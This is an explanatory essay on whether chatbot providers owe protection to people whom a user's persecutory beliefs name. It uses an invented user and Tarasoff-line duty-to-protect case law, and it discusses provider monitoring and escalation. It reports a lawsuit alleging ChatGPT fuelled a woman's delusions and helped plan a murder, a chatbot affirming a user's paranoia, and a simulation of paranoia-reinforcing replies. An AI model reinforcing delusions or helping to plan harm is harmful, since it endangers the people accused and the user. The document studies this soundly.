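# When a user's persecutory beliefs name real people: does an AI owe them protection?

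## Persecutory beliefs, the people they name, and who could protect them

When a patient threatens a particular person, the clinician may owe that person protection under a rule that American courts and legislatures have developed since California's Tarasoff case in the 1970s. People now also tell chatbots that a relative, a former partner or a colleague means them harm, and a few have gone on to harass or kill the person they accused. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder. Neither law nor ethics has settled whether the chatbot, or the company that runs it, owes the accused person similar protection.

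Neil, an invented user, is forty and shares a house with his sister Joanne. In the first week he asks a chatbot why tea might taste of metal. A week later he mentions stomach cramps, adds that Joanne makes the tea, and asks which poisons have a taste. By the fourth week he has stopped eating anything he did not buy himself, and he writes mostly between two and four in the morning. Joanne moves out. Neil takes this as a confession, and in the sixth week he asks the chatbot to find the address of her new flat. He never writes that he will hurt her, and his messages don't show whether she has put anything in his tea.

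### Persecutory beliefs and persecutory delusions

A persecutory belief is a belief that particular people intend to harm the believer. If Neil had blamed lead in an old kettle, his belief would not have been persecutory, because it would not have involved anyone intending to harm him. A persecutory belief may be true, since people do sometimes poison their relatives. It may be an honest mistake, which Neil would drop once a laboratory found nothing in the tea. Or it may be a persecutory delusion, meaning a false persecutory belief that the believer holds firmly despite contrary evidence. In that case, Neil would conclude that Joanne had interfered with the laboratory's result. Joanne is the named person, meaning a real and identifiable third party whom a user believes to be a persecutor, whether or not the belief is true.

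In *A counterweight model for understanding and treating persecutory delusions*, the psychologists Freeman, Isham and Waite (2025) treat persecutory delusions as the extreme end of a range of paranoia in the general population, in which many people have a few paranoid thoughts and a small number have many. They describe a delusion as an attempt to make sense of events, which goes wrong because the person's ordinary judgements about whom to trust have tipped too far towards mistrust. People also vary in how strongly they believe their delusions. *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions*, a 2016 trial with thirty patients, admitted people who held their delusion with as little as 50% conviction.

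The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion, which *Depressive delusions* quotes, requires the believer to persist despite "incontrovertible and obvious proof or evidence to the contrary". That is hard to judge from a transcript, because Neil's messages can show how sure he is and how he responds when the chatbot raises doubts, but they cannot show that he is wrong. Evidence that Neil is paranoid would not clear Joanne either. Freeman and colleagues point out that a paranoid person can also face genuine threats, and that patients are more likely than other people to live in difficult settings and to meet hostility.

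### Why the accused is so often someone close

Many persecutory delusions accuse nobody in particular. None of the six examples of patients' beliefs given in the virtual reality trial picks out a particular living person, and the least specific is "Someone intends to kill me." But Bell, Mills and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Social Cognition in Light of Psychosis*, cite a study of psychiatric patients in which the persecutors were human in 81.2% of cases and identifiable to the patient in 53.6%. An "identifiable victim" is someone whom the holder of the information could pick out, by name or with moderate effort, so a persecutor whom the patient can identify may not qualify. "My sister Joanne" meets this definition, but "the man on the number 12 bus" probably doesn't, even if Neil could recognise him.

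For *The content of delusions in a sample of South African Xhosa* (Campbell, Sibeko and colleagues, 2017), nurses interviewed 200 Xhosa people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, 172 of whom believed that others were plotting against them. Of those 172, 59% blamed family, friends or neighbours, 38% blamed people in general, and 8.5% blamed colleagues, other patients or hospital staff. Some blamed more than one group. The sample was mostly male and came entirely from hospitals and clinics in two provinces, so the percentages would not carry over to chatbot users, but the patients showed a marked tendency to blame people they knew.

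Bell and colleagues doubt that frequent contact with people such as relatives explains why delusions are about people in the first place, because social isolation raises the risk of psychosis. They look instead to our ordinary ability to think about absent people and reason about what they are up to, which matters because most everyday talk about people concerns someone absent. On this view, a delusion is a malfunction of that ability.

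This account explains why there is a persecutor at all, but not why Neil settles on his sister rather than a stranger. For that, something closer to the simple answer may be right. If a delusion is an attempt to explain events, someone trying to explain a bitter cup of tea will suspect the people with access to the kitchen. A caregiver in *Schizophrenia*, a 2023 study of Baloch families looking after patients, described a woman who thought her food was poisoned and would drink only the hot, salty water from the tap in the yard. Of the 78 patients in the Xhosa study who offered a motive for the plot, 71 said jealousy. That answer fits a widespread local belief that jealous people cause misfortune through witchcraft, but it also presupposes a persecutor who knows something of the patient's life. People who feel unsafe also commonly withdraw, which leaves them fewer people to suspect, and those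 who remain tend to be family.

### What the company can see

The provider is the company that runs a conversational AI system and holds its conversation records. In some respects it is better placed to notice a risk than anyone else in Neil's life. A friend hears about the tea once and a clinician might see him for an hour a month, while the provider has six weeks of timestamped messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message can look harmless alone while the pattern across a long conversation, or across several, suggests something more worrying. The timestamps may also show that Neil is sleeping badly, though he may just work nights. *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions* (Freeman and Garety, 2014) lists sleep disturbance among six main proximal causes of paranoia. The request for Joanne's address is probably the most telling item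 in the record, and neither a friend nor a doctor would normally learn of it.

A provider may hold a record of a conversation that no one there has read. At OpenAI, automated systems scan for signs of trouble, and trained staff look at an account or conversation after something has flagged it. The psychiatrists and AI researchers Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue in *Technological folie à deux* (2025) that content filters catch overt statements, such as frank talk of suicide, but are fairly insensitive to a belief that hardens gradually. Neil's messages show that gradual hardening. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had strengthened ChatGPT's recognition of subtle warning signs across long conversations, but the announcement gave no error rates. The record is also incomplete, since the provider won't know if Neil looks up the address with an ordinary search engine.

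The provider lacks nearly all the information a clinician would seek out. It cannot see Neil's face or hear whether he is drunk, and it does not know whether he has attacked anyone before or owns a weapon unless he says so. Freeman and colleagues describe an assessment that begins with the belief and the evidence for it, then covers anxiety, past events, the precautions the patient takes, worry, sleep and, usually last, how much control the persecutors seem to have. A chatbot could ask many of the same questions, but it would have only Neil's typed answers to go on. Nobody has heard from Joanne, and the same transcript would read very differently if she said that she had changed the brand of tea than if she said that he broke her wrist last spring.

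These gaps matter because a provider may have to act before it can close them. Escalation is any step beyond the chatbot's own reply, from human review to contacting the police or the named person. An escalation policy is the provider's rules for which conversations it escalates, to whom, and on what evidence. A threshold is the level of evidence at which the policy requires or permits a given step. The threshold for letting a trained reviewer read Neil's messages can sensibly be lower than the one for sending a police officer to his home.

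Suppose the provider sends Neil's messages to the police, but he would never have harmed his sister. His case is a false positive, meaning a conversation escalated as dangerous when no violence would have followed. This is true even if he is severely deluded, because the policy is meant to detect violence, not illness. A policy's positive predictive value is the share of its escalated cases in which the danger was real. That share depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often violence occurs among everyone the provider screens.

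### The model and the provider

It is natural to say after a killing that "the AI should have warned her", but "the AI" could refer to either of two parties that might have had a duty. One is the model, the trained system that produces the text, which chooses its reply to Neil. When he asks which poisons taste of metal, it can treat the question as chemistry, agree that Joanne looks guilty, or ask what else has changed lately and suggest that he see a doctor and have a blood test. In an ordinary consumer chatbot, the model can do little more than reply to Neil, and it has no way to telephone Joanne.

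The chatbot's reply still affects her safety. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), a polemical piece by Frances and Ramos, who call it "necessarily anecdotal", mentions a chatbot that agreed with a user that his neighbours were spying on him. Dohnány and colleagues tried to show the mechanism in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot in one of six manners, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. They discussed an unsettling event at work, and suspicion on each side raised suspicion on the other. No human took part, the researchers had told some of the chatbots to feed the paranoia, and the model is several generations old, so the result shows that such a loop can occur but is little evidence of how often it does. Flatly contradicting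 the user is not an easy remedy either, since direct challenge seldom shifts a belief of this kind, according to Freeman and colleagues.

The provider is an organisation with staff, money and legal obligations. It trains the model, keeps the records, employs the reviewers and writes the escalation policy, and Joanne's family could sue it. OpenAI's account of its safety work roughly separates the model's behaviour, such as what ChatGPT learns to refuse and how it tries to calm a conversation, from the company's detection, human review, bans and contact with the police. Some measures involve both. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when the user showed signs of fixating on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI might pause an account after several such endings.

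Philosophers can dispute whether a model can owe anyone anything. But the provider has to train it to give Neil some reply, so there is still a practical question about what that reply should be.

### Three duties and four questions

A duty to warn is an obligation to tell a threatened person or the police about the danger. A therapist whose patient says he will stab his landlord on Friday can meet this duty by phoning the landlord. A duty to protect is a wider obligation to take reasonable steps against the danger, and a warning is only one possible step. The same therapist might arrange for a hospital to admit the patient that afternoon, without the landlord ever hearing of it. For a provider, reasonable steps could include changing how the model answers Neil, which might make Joanne safer even if she is told nothing.

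A duty to report is a statutory obligation to notify an authority when stated conditions are met. American law already requires online companies that become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026. The material itself triggers the report, so the company does not have to predict what the user will do next. Nothing Neil has typed is a trigger of that kind, so a statute meant to cover him would have to define one.

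People arguing about Neil and Joanne tend to shift between four questions: what the law now requires of the provider, what the law should require, what morality requires, and what a provider may do voluntarily.

Much of the argument over present law is about whether there is a special relationship, a legally recognised tie that makes one party responsible for controlling or protecting another. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If the court agrees, the ruling will help settle OpenAI's liability in that case, but it will not show that the law is as it should be.

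A discussion can move from what the law is to what it should be within two sentences. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) quotes the lab's co-director, the law professor Ryan Calo, as saying that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt has an obligation to warn them, which is an existing rule. Calo then raises the possibility of extending the rule to cases where people use a chatbot in place of a therapist: "One wonders whether that would be appropriate here". Someone could accept the rule for therapists and reject the extension, perhaps because a company facing lawsuits would report every frightened user it had.

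People can have moral duties that no court will enforce. If Neil had told all this to an old friend and then asked for Joanne's new address, most people would think the friend should at least refuse and ring her, whether or not the friend could be sued for staying silent. It does not follow that the law should punish silence, or that a company with hundreds of millions of users is in the same position as the friend.

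A provider acting voluntarily may disclose only what privacy law and its own promises allow. Under its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) generally requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American police the content of a conversation, except where it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. It also refers cases to the police without being asked. Constantin reports more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but the total does not show how many involved a named person or how many of the dangers were real. The company's description of this practice has become firmer. In an earlier statement, which Al-Sibai quoted in the magazine Futurism, OpenAI wrote that "we may refer" a case to law enforcement when reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April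 2026 the wording for an imminent and credible risk was "we notify law enforcement", though this is still company policy and OpenAI can change it again.

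## The clinician's duty to protect since the Tarasoff case

In August 1969 a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, notified the police about a patient named Prosenjit Poddar, much as OpenAI now notifies them about some of its users. No court had required the psychologist to do this. Poddar went on to kill the woman he had threatened, and her parents' lawsuit produced the rule that most American law on a clinician's duty to protect is based on.

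### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

The Supreme Court of California decided *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) before any trial, so its account of the facts comes from what Tatiana Tarasoff's parents alleged. Poddar, a voluntary outpatient at the university's hospital, told his therapist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. Moore and two psychiatrists agreed that Poddar should be held in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help, first orally and then by letter. Officers picked Poddar up, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter and ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes and to take no steps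 to detain Poddar.

Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother, who would hardly have agreed had he known, to share an apartment with him near her home. On 27 October, shortly after she got back, Poddar went to her house and killed her.

Her parents sued the therapists, the police and the university. A trial judge dismissed the case, holding that the facts they alleged gave them no claim against any of the defendants, and they appealed that ruling. The case later settled, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless.

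### From a duty to warn to a duty to protect

The Supreme Court of California ruled twice in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*. Its first decision, in 1974, held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a warning is essential to avert danger from a patient must give that warning. The court based this duty mainly on the therapists' relationship with Poddar. It also reasoned that their "bungled attempt" to confine him might have put him off further therapy and so made him more dangerous, in which case they had helped create the danger and had to warn Tatiana Tarasoff of it.

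After rehearing the case, the court replaced that opinion in July 1976. Under the new rule, a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Warning the victim became one way to do this, along with telling someone likely to pass the warning on, notifying the police, or taking whatever other steps the circumstances reasonably required. The court no longer used the second ground, about making the danger worse, in its reasoning on the therapists.

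After this change, a therapist may be able to meet the duty without warning the victim. But a single report to the police may not be enough if the therapist knows that it achieved nothing, and the court thought this might be true of Moore's report. By the time Tatiana came home, the defendant therapists knew that the police had released Poddar.

Justice Tobriner, writing for the majority, treated "duty" as a policy conclusion that the law should make one person pay for harm to another. In California, people are usually liable for harm that their carelessness foreseeably causes. But when avoiding the harm would mean controlling someone else or warning about them, the traditional rule is that people have no duty to act. Under that rule, a stranger who overheard Poddar on a bus could legally have kept quiet. The court called the rule "morally questionable" and said it survived because of practical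 difficulties, since in some situations fifty people might all have failed to help.

The law makes an exception when a person has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim, in which case he may have to act. Moore had no such relationship with Tatiana, but the court held that his relationship with Poddar was enough. Its closest analogy was infectious disease, where American courts had already held doctors liable to people who caught an illness from a patient when the doctor had carelessly missed the diagnosis or failed to warn the family. The court also relied on a 1967 case in which the Veterans Administration placed a psychiatric patient on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's background. The farmer let the patient come and go in his free time, and the patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her.

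The police in Poddar's case had held him and had read Moore's letter, yet the court ruled that they owed Tatiana no warning, because they had no special relationship with her or with him. Knowing about the danger did not create the duty. (Whether a company that runs a chatbot stands in such a relationship to its users is a separate question.)

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than they are right. Tobriner replied that therapists had to use only the skill of a reasonable member of their profession, and that a therapist who did so and guessed wrong would not be liable. He added that the therapists in this case had predicted the violence correctly. He also noted that an unnecessary warning harms the patient but doesn't lock him up, and the court thought some unnecessary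 warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that others might save.

The second objection was confidentiality. The court accepted that patients need to speak freely and that few threats made in therapy are carried out, so therapists should not routinely reveal them. But it found that California's legislature had already made an exception for dangerous patients in the rules on what therapists can keep out of court, and that medical ethics allowed disclosure to protect the community. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," Tobriner wrote. The court still held that therapists may disclose only what is necessary to avert danger to others, and must do it discreetly.

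Someone suing under the 1976 rule has to prove that the therapist had a professional relationship with the patient, that the therapist recognised or should have recognised a serious danger of violence, that the victim was foreseeable, and that the therapist's failure to take reasonable care led to the harm. Most later disputes have been about the danger of violence and whether the victim was foreseeable.

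### What the dissenting judges feared

Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because the therapists had predicted the killing. He objected to extending the duty to therapists who "should have" predicted violence. If psychiatrists could not forecast violence, he argued, courts had no professional standard for deciding when one should have done so, and the majority was leaving reality for "the wonderland of clairvoyance". He also doubted that the therapists needed to do more than notify the police.

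Justice Clark, joined by Justice McComb, rejected the duty altogether. He read California's mental health legislation as forbidding the disclosure that the majority now required, so therapists could be liable whether they disclosed or not. Even without that statute, he thought the duty would do harm. Some people who needed treatment would stay away, others would hold back what they were thinking, and those whose therapist reported them would stop trusting the therapist. Clark predicted that therapists worried about lawsuits would also commit too many patients to hospital, and that violence would increase overall.

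His evidence on prediction included 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. A court decision forced their transfer to ordinary hospitals anyway, and over the next year only seven did anything serious enough to be sent back. This shows that the psychiatrists were far too pessimistic about how these people would behave there. It is weaker evidence of how they would have behaved at home, since only a fifth had returned to the community by the end of the year.

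The majority called the predictions about treatment speculative, noting that psychiatrists had made similar forecasts a few years earlier, in a case about disclosure in court, and that there was no sign they had come true. Neither side had studies of how a duty to warn affects patients, because no such duty had existed long enough for anyone to study. California's legislature later accepted Mosk's objection, and one close to Clark's prevailed in Texas.

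### How far the class of victims extends

Poddar's threat was against one woman, Tatiana, whom his therapist could have identified after a moment's thought. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1980, a juvenile offender called James had said that if the county released him he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, but he did not say which child. The county released him to his mother on temporary leave, and within twenty-four hours he murdered a small boy who lived a few doors away.

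The court held, by five votes to two, that the county had owed nobody a warning because the boy belonged to a large group of possible targets. The majority thought that general warnings about every released offender would be so numerous that people would ignore them. It saw little use in telling the police, who would have no obligation to act, or James's mother, who was unlikely to alert the neighbours.

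Tobriner dissented from this reading of his own judgment. He argued that whether anyone could identify the victim affected only what reasonable care required. If the county could not single out the boy's parents to warn, it should at least have told James's mother, who might then have kept James away from small children. This seems the better reading of the 1976 opinion, which described warnings as one measure among several. But Thompson concerned a county releasing an offender, and the majority was partly protecting California's system of probation and parole, so its reasoning does not apply straightforwardly to therapists.

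A federal court in Nebraska took the wider view in the same year. In Lipari v. Sears, Roebuck, a psychiatric day patient fired a shotgun into a crowded nightclub. The court held that his therapists could owe a duty to anyone they should reasonably have foreseen he would endanger, even though nobody could have identified the people in the club beforehand.

Jablonski v. United States, which a federal appeals court decided under California law in 1983, fell between the two. Phillip Jablonski's partner, Melinda Kimball, drove him to a veterans' hospital after he had attacked her mother. He made no specific threat against Kimball, and the staff let him go home without requesting his earlier medical records, which described violence towards his former wife. He killed Kimball soon afterwards. The court found her identifiable enough because his history showed that the women closest to him were in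 danger. A patient's record could therefore identify a victim he had never threatened, and staff could be at fault for not checking it.

In *Hedlund v. Superior Court* (1983), the Supreme Court of California extended the duty to a child sitting next to the intended victim. Stephen Wilson had told two psychologists that he meant to injure LaNita Wilson, who was also their patient. They did not warn her, and he shot her. She had thrown herself over her two-year-old son, Darryl, who escaped serious physical injury but suffered psychological harm. The court held by four votes to three that Darryl could sue, because a therapist should expect a young child to be near his mother. It left open whether the duty covered every bystander.

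Mosk dissented again. He complained that the majority was still treating dangerousness as something a clinician could detect with a stethoscope.

### Section 43.92 and the need for a threat

California's legislature responded in 1985 with section 43.92 of the Civil Code. Under it, a psychotherapist is not liable for damages for failing to predict a patient's violence or to protect anyone from it, unless the patient has told the therapist of a "serious threat of physical violence" and the therapist could reasonably identify the person threatened. This removed the "should have" standard that Mosk had attacked, so a therapist who carelessly misses the signs of danger is not liable for damages if the patient has made no threat.

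The first draft of the bill required an "actual" threat. Legislators changed the word to "serious" after the state's attorney general pointed out that "actual" might leave out a believable threat with a condition attached, such as "I'm going to kill X if ...".

A therapist discharges the duty by making reasonable efforts to communicate the threat to the victim and a law enforcement agency. The law professor Lior (2026) notes in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that a 2013 amendment renamed the duty to "warn and protect" a duty to "protect", though these two notifications still satisfy it. The new name is slightly misleading because only warnings guarantee immunity. A therapist who relies on another measure, such as a hospital admission, may have acted reasonably but could have to persuade a jury of that.

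David Goldstein, a family therapist in Los Angeles, was in that position. His patient Geno Colello, a former police officer, was in despair because his ex-girlfriend was seeing another man, Keith Ewing. On 21 June 2001 Colello told his father that he was thinking of harming Ewing, and his father called Goldstein. Goldstein arranged for a hospital to admit Colello that evening. The next day, when Goldstein heard that the hospital planned to discharge Colello, he urged the psychiatrist there to keep him over the weekend, but the psychiatrist discharged him. On 23 June Colello killed Ewing and then himself. Goldstein had not warned Ewing or the police.

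Goldstein argued that section 43.92 protected him because he had heard about the threat from the patient's father. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), the California Court of Appeal rejected this, holding that a threat counts as the patient's communication when a member of his immediate family passes it on to help with his treatment. The judges were unwilling to let a therapist act on such a call to help the patient but not to protect the victim. In *The Two Ewing Cases and Tarasoff* (2005), Jensen, a lawyer writing for California's family therapists, compared this ruling and a companion one about the hospital to earthquakes in the profession.

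The judgment was narrower than that reaction suggests. A relative's report lifts the therapist's immunity only if it conveys an actual threat, not just the relative's belief that the patient is dangerous. The therapist must also believe that the patient poses a risk of grave bodily injury. A therapist who dismisses a credible threat may therefore be better placed in court than one who takes it seriously. But a jury can infer what a therapist believed from what he did, and Goldstein's efforts to keep Colello in hospital might have counted against him.

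The court also considered what Colello himself had told Goldstein. Colello knew Ewing's name and address, had driven past his house, had intercepted telephone messages from him, and was afraid of losing control, but he denied meaning to do anything. The California Courts of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that, without the father's call, these facts would not have shown that Goldstein knew Colello intended to cause grave injury.

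### Washington's wider duty

Washington's Supreme Court took the opposite position in *Volk v. DeMeerleer*, decided in December 2016. The case concerned a psychiatrist, Howard Ashby, whose patient had never threatened or named his victims in treatment. Ashby had treated the patient, Jan DeMeerleer, as an outpatient for bipolar disorder for nearly nine years. During that time DeMeerleer described suicidal and homicidal thoughts and often failed to take his medication. After someone vandalised his truck in 2005, he took two loaded guns to the spot and waited for the culprits to come back.

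At their last appointment, in April 2010, DeMeerleer told Ashby that he had suicidal thoughts but would not act on them. Ashby noted that DeMeerleer's mood was unstable and kept him on the same drugs. That July, Rebecca Schiering ended her relationship with DeMeerleer for good. A day or two later, he killed her and her nine-year-old son Philip, tried to kill another of her sons, and then took his own life.

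The court held that once a therapist and an outpatient have a definite, established and continuing relationship, the therapist must take reasonable care, by the standards of the profession, to protect the patient's foreseeable victims, even if none of them has been named. Ashby argued that he could not control a man who came to his office by choice and went home afterwards. The majority replied that a therapist's responsibility is proportional to his control. A therapist can monitor an outpatient's mental state and medication more closely, involve the patient's family, or tell the patient that he faces involuntary hospital treatment if he does not cooperate. The majority also relied on research suggesting that earlier rulings of this kind had not led to more involuntary commitments.

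A jury still had to decide whether Ashby should have foreseen the attack. Friends and relatives who had seen DeMeerleer in his last days swore that they had noticed nothing wrong. But a forensic psychiatrist testified that Ashby had relied too much on what his patient chose to report, and that proper questions might have revealed violent thoughts about Schiering and her children. The duty in Washington can therefore include asking about violent thoughts before a patient makes any threat, whereas a therapist in California may wait for one.

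NWSidebar's *Mental Health Professionals Now Subject to Expanding Tort Liability* (2017), an article on the state bar association's blog, warned of "detrimental, long-lasting consequences" for the professions. Physicians Insurance's *Guidance on New Duty to Warn or Protect Standards* (2017), which the state's hospital and medical associations helped write, told clinicians that the wider class of victims applied outside involuntary commitment proceedings. A separate Washington statute covers those proceedings and refers to an actual threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Oddly, a psychiatrist may therefore owe less to strangers when deciding whether to detain a patient than when seeing him by appointment. PsychiatryOnline noted that the ruling binds only clinicians in Washington.

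### Texas and the rest of the states

The Supreme Court of Texas refused to create the duty in Thapar v. Zezulka (1999). The case resembles that of a user who accuses a relative. Renu Thapar, a psychiatrist, had treated Freddy Ray Lilly for several years, and her diagnosis included paranoid and delusional beliefs about his stepfather, Henry Zezulka. In August 1988 Lilly told her that he felt like killing Zezulka but had decided not to. He spent a week in hospital and shot Zezulka dead within a month of his discharge. Zezulka's widow sued because Thapar had warned neither the family nor the police.

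The court based its refusal on the state's confidentiality statute. The statute allowed mental health professionals to tell medical or law enforcement personnel about a probable and imminent physical injury, but it did not require them to, and it did not permit them to tell the person in danger. A duty to warn Zezulka would have required Thapar to make a disclosure the statute did not allow. The judges also worried that a therapist would have to decide quickly whether a threat was real, and that the patient could sue her if she disclosed it and the victim's family could sue her if she didn't. Clark had made much the same argument in 1976. It was stronger in Texas, where the legislature had listed who could be told and left out the victim.

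By Lior's count in April 2026, 29 states impose a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 have a permissive duty, and four recognise neither. A permissive duty, such as the one in Texas, allows a therapist to disclose a threat but doesn't require it.

The count is a useful guide to how many states have abandoned the old rule that nobody has to warn, but it is much less useful for working out what a therapist must do in any one of them. California and Washington both impose mandatory duties, but Schiering's family could sue in Washington over a patient who had made no threat, while section 43.92 would have defeated the same claim in California.

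### Disclosure in Canada and England

In Smith v. Jones (1999), the leading Canadian case, a psychiatrist asked the courts for permission to disclose a man's plan to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in a particular district of Vancouver. The man, who was charged with a violent sexual assault, had told the psychiatrist about the plan during an assessment arranged by his own lawyer. Their conversation was therefore covered by lawyer-client privilege, which Canadian courts protect more closely than almost any other confidence.

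The Supreme Court of Canada allowed disclosure and set out three factors for deciding when public safety outweighs the privilege. They are clarity (a clear risk to an identifiable person or group), seriousness (a risk of death or serious bodily harm) and imminence, which the court explained as a sense of urgency rather than a fixed number of hours or days. A group as large as the prostitutes of one district could qualify, because the man had described his plan in such detail. The boy's case in Thompson might have been stronger under this test than it was in California, although the test would only have permitted the county to speak, without requiring it to. The court did not decide whether a psychiatrist who stayed silent would be liable to a victim.

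English law also approaches the problem mainly through the limits of confidentiality. In W v Egdell, a 1989 Court of Appeal case, a man who had killed five people sought a move towards release from a secure hospital. His solicitors commissioned a report from an independent psychiatrist, Dr Egdell, who concluded that the man was still dangerous and had a long-standing interest in home-made bombs. The solicitors withdrew the application and did not disclose the report, so Egdell sent it to the hospital, and a copy went on to the Home Office. The man sued Egdell for breach of confidence and lost. The court held that a real risk to public safety justified disclosing the report to the authorities responsible for the man. It did not hold that Egdell would have been liable to a future victim if he had kept quiet.

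### What Neil's therapist would owe Joanne

Suppose Neil tells his therapist that his sister has been poisoning his tea. He is certain of it, but he makes no threat, and nobody in the family has reported one.

In California, section 43.92 would protect the therapist from a claim by Joanne or her family if Neil later attacked her. Joanne is plainly identifiable, but Neil has only accused her and hasn't threatened to hurt her. The answer would probably be the same if Neil said he was trying to find her new address, since Colello already knew where Ewing lived and had driven past the house. A call from their mother saying she was frightened of what Neil might do wouldn't change the answer either. But if she said Neil had talked of making Joanne drink the poison herself, the therapist would have to consider whether to believe it.

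A therapist in Texas would have no legally enforceable duty to Joanne, even if Neil threatened her. The statute would not allow the therapist to phone Joanne, but she could tell a doctor or the police if she thought Neil would probably injure someone soon. An accusation of poisoning alone gives her little basis for thinking so, and Neil might sue her for disclosing it.

In Washington, the therapist could be liable even though Neil made no threat, because she already owes reasonable care to his foreseeable victims. The dispute would be about whether Joanne was one and what a competent therapist would have done. Neil gives less cause for alarm than DeMeerleer did, since he has no known history of homicidal thoughts or of waiting for anyone with a gun, but he has told the therapist exactly whom he blames. An expert witness could well say that she should have asked what he meant to do about the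 poisoning, whether he had ever hurt anyone, and whether he owned a weapon.

If he answered calmly and convincingly, the law might require only that the therapist treat him and see him again the following week. If he said he would kill Joanne if she ever came near his kitchen again, the therapist in Washington would have to do more. A therapist in California would have to decide whether she believed him, because a conditional threat can still be serious. If she did, she would fulfill her duty by calling Joanne and the police.

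## Whether an AI company stands in a special relationship to its users

Neil's therapist in Washington would owe Joanne reasonable care because of her professional relationship with Neil. Suppose instead that Neil has no therapist and has told only the chatbot about the tea. Anyone who thinks the provider owes Joanne similar care has to defend five premises:

1. The provider has a special relationship with Neil.
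2. It knows, or should know, that he is dangerous.
3. Joanne is an identifiable victim.
4. The provider can do something effective to protect her.
5. Public policy does not forbid the duty.

Whether Neil is dangerous and whether Joanne is identifiable depend on what he has written, and a therapist reading the same words would have much the same difficulty judging either. An AI company differs from a therapist mostly in its relationship with the user, what it can do about him, and how many other people a duty to protect would affect.

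### The general rule and California's two steps

American judges often start from the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, sets out its view of the common law. The rule the court applied in Tarasoff, with its exception for special relationships, is section 315 of the second Restatement (1965).

Joanne would struggle to show a relationship of her own with the provider, since she may never have used the chatbot. Someone who has written to the company about a user has a slightly stronger case, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) sets out a negligence claim against OpenAI by a woman who says she did that. But in Poddar's case, a letter about the danger did not create a duty for the police. Joanne's better argument rests on the provider's relationship with Neil.

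The third Restatement of Torts, in a volume published in 2012, lists those who may have to protect outsiders from someone dangerous: parents of dependent children, custodians such as prisons, employers whose jobs make the harm easier to commit, and mental health professionals. The drafters left the list open, so a court could add chatbot providers, but it would have to explain what those providers have in common with the parties already listed.

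California's courts approach the matter in two steps, which the state's Supreme Court set out in Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021). Three athletes had sued over sexual abuse by their coach when they were teenagers. The defendants included USA Taekwondo, which ran the sport and required coaches to register with it, and the United States Olympic Committee, which certified USA Taekwondo. The Court of Appeal had let the claim against USA Taekwondo go ahead because the organization could control the coach, for instance by barring him. The Olympic Committee had power over USA Taekwondo but not directly over the coach, so it owed the athletes no duty.

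The Supreme Court agreed that the Olympic Committee was not liable and explained the order in which judges should reason. They must first find a special relationship, or some other circumstance that creates a duty to protect, such as that the defendant added to the danger. They consider the policy factors from Rowland v. Christian (1968) only after finding one. Three factors concern how foreseeable and certain the injury was and how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with it. The other four are moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance.

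The athletes wanted to use the Rowland factors to establish a duty, but the court held that the factors can only limit or cancel a duty that already exists. This is a serious obstacle for Joanne. Even if telephoning her would be easy and the danger were obvious, those facts would not help her in a California court until she had shown a special relationship or some other source of duty.

### What a therapist, a university and a telephone company owe

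Courts have treated relationships as special because one party controls the other or depends on the other for protection. A professional's expertise may also matter. Payment is often involved, but it seems to have little influence on whether courts treat a relationship as special.

A therapist has weak control over an outpatient, as Ashby argued in Washington, because the patient can quit treatment. The therapist's expertise partly makes up for this. The patient comes to the therapist to have his mental state assessed, and the court in Tarasoff measured the therapist's conduct against the skill of the profession. The patient also relies on the therapist for treatment. A therapist at a free clinic would presumably owe a victim the same care as one who charges.

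The university case closest to Neil's is Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court (2018). A UCLA student who heard voices and believed that other students were insulting him stabbed a classmate, Katherine Rosen, in a chemistry laboratory. California's Supreme Court held that a university must take reasonable care to protect its students from foreseeable violence in the classroom, because students depend on the university for a safe place to study, the university controls that place, and the duty covers a limited group rather than the general public. The resemblance to Neil's case is a little misleading, though. UCLA owed Rosen this duty because she was its student, so the ruling would not have helped the attacker's sister if he had stabbed her across town.

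Employers have more control than therapists, since they can give orders and dismiss people, and they pay the person who may be dangerous, whereas patients pay their therapists. But the Restatement limits an employer's duty to harm that the job makes easier. A repair company may be liable if an employee attacks a customer after the job got him into her home. It ordinarily owes no duty to the employee's brother just because it hears that the employee hates him.

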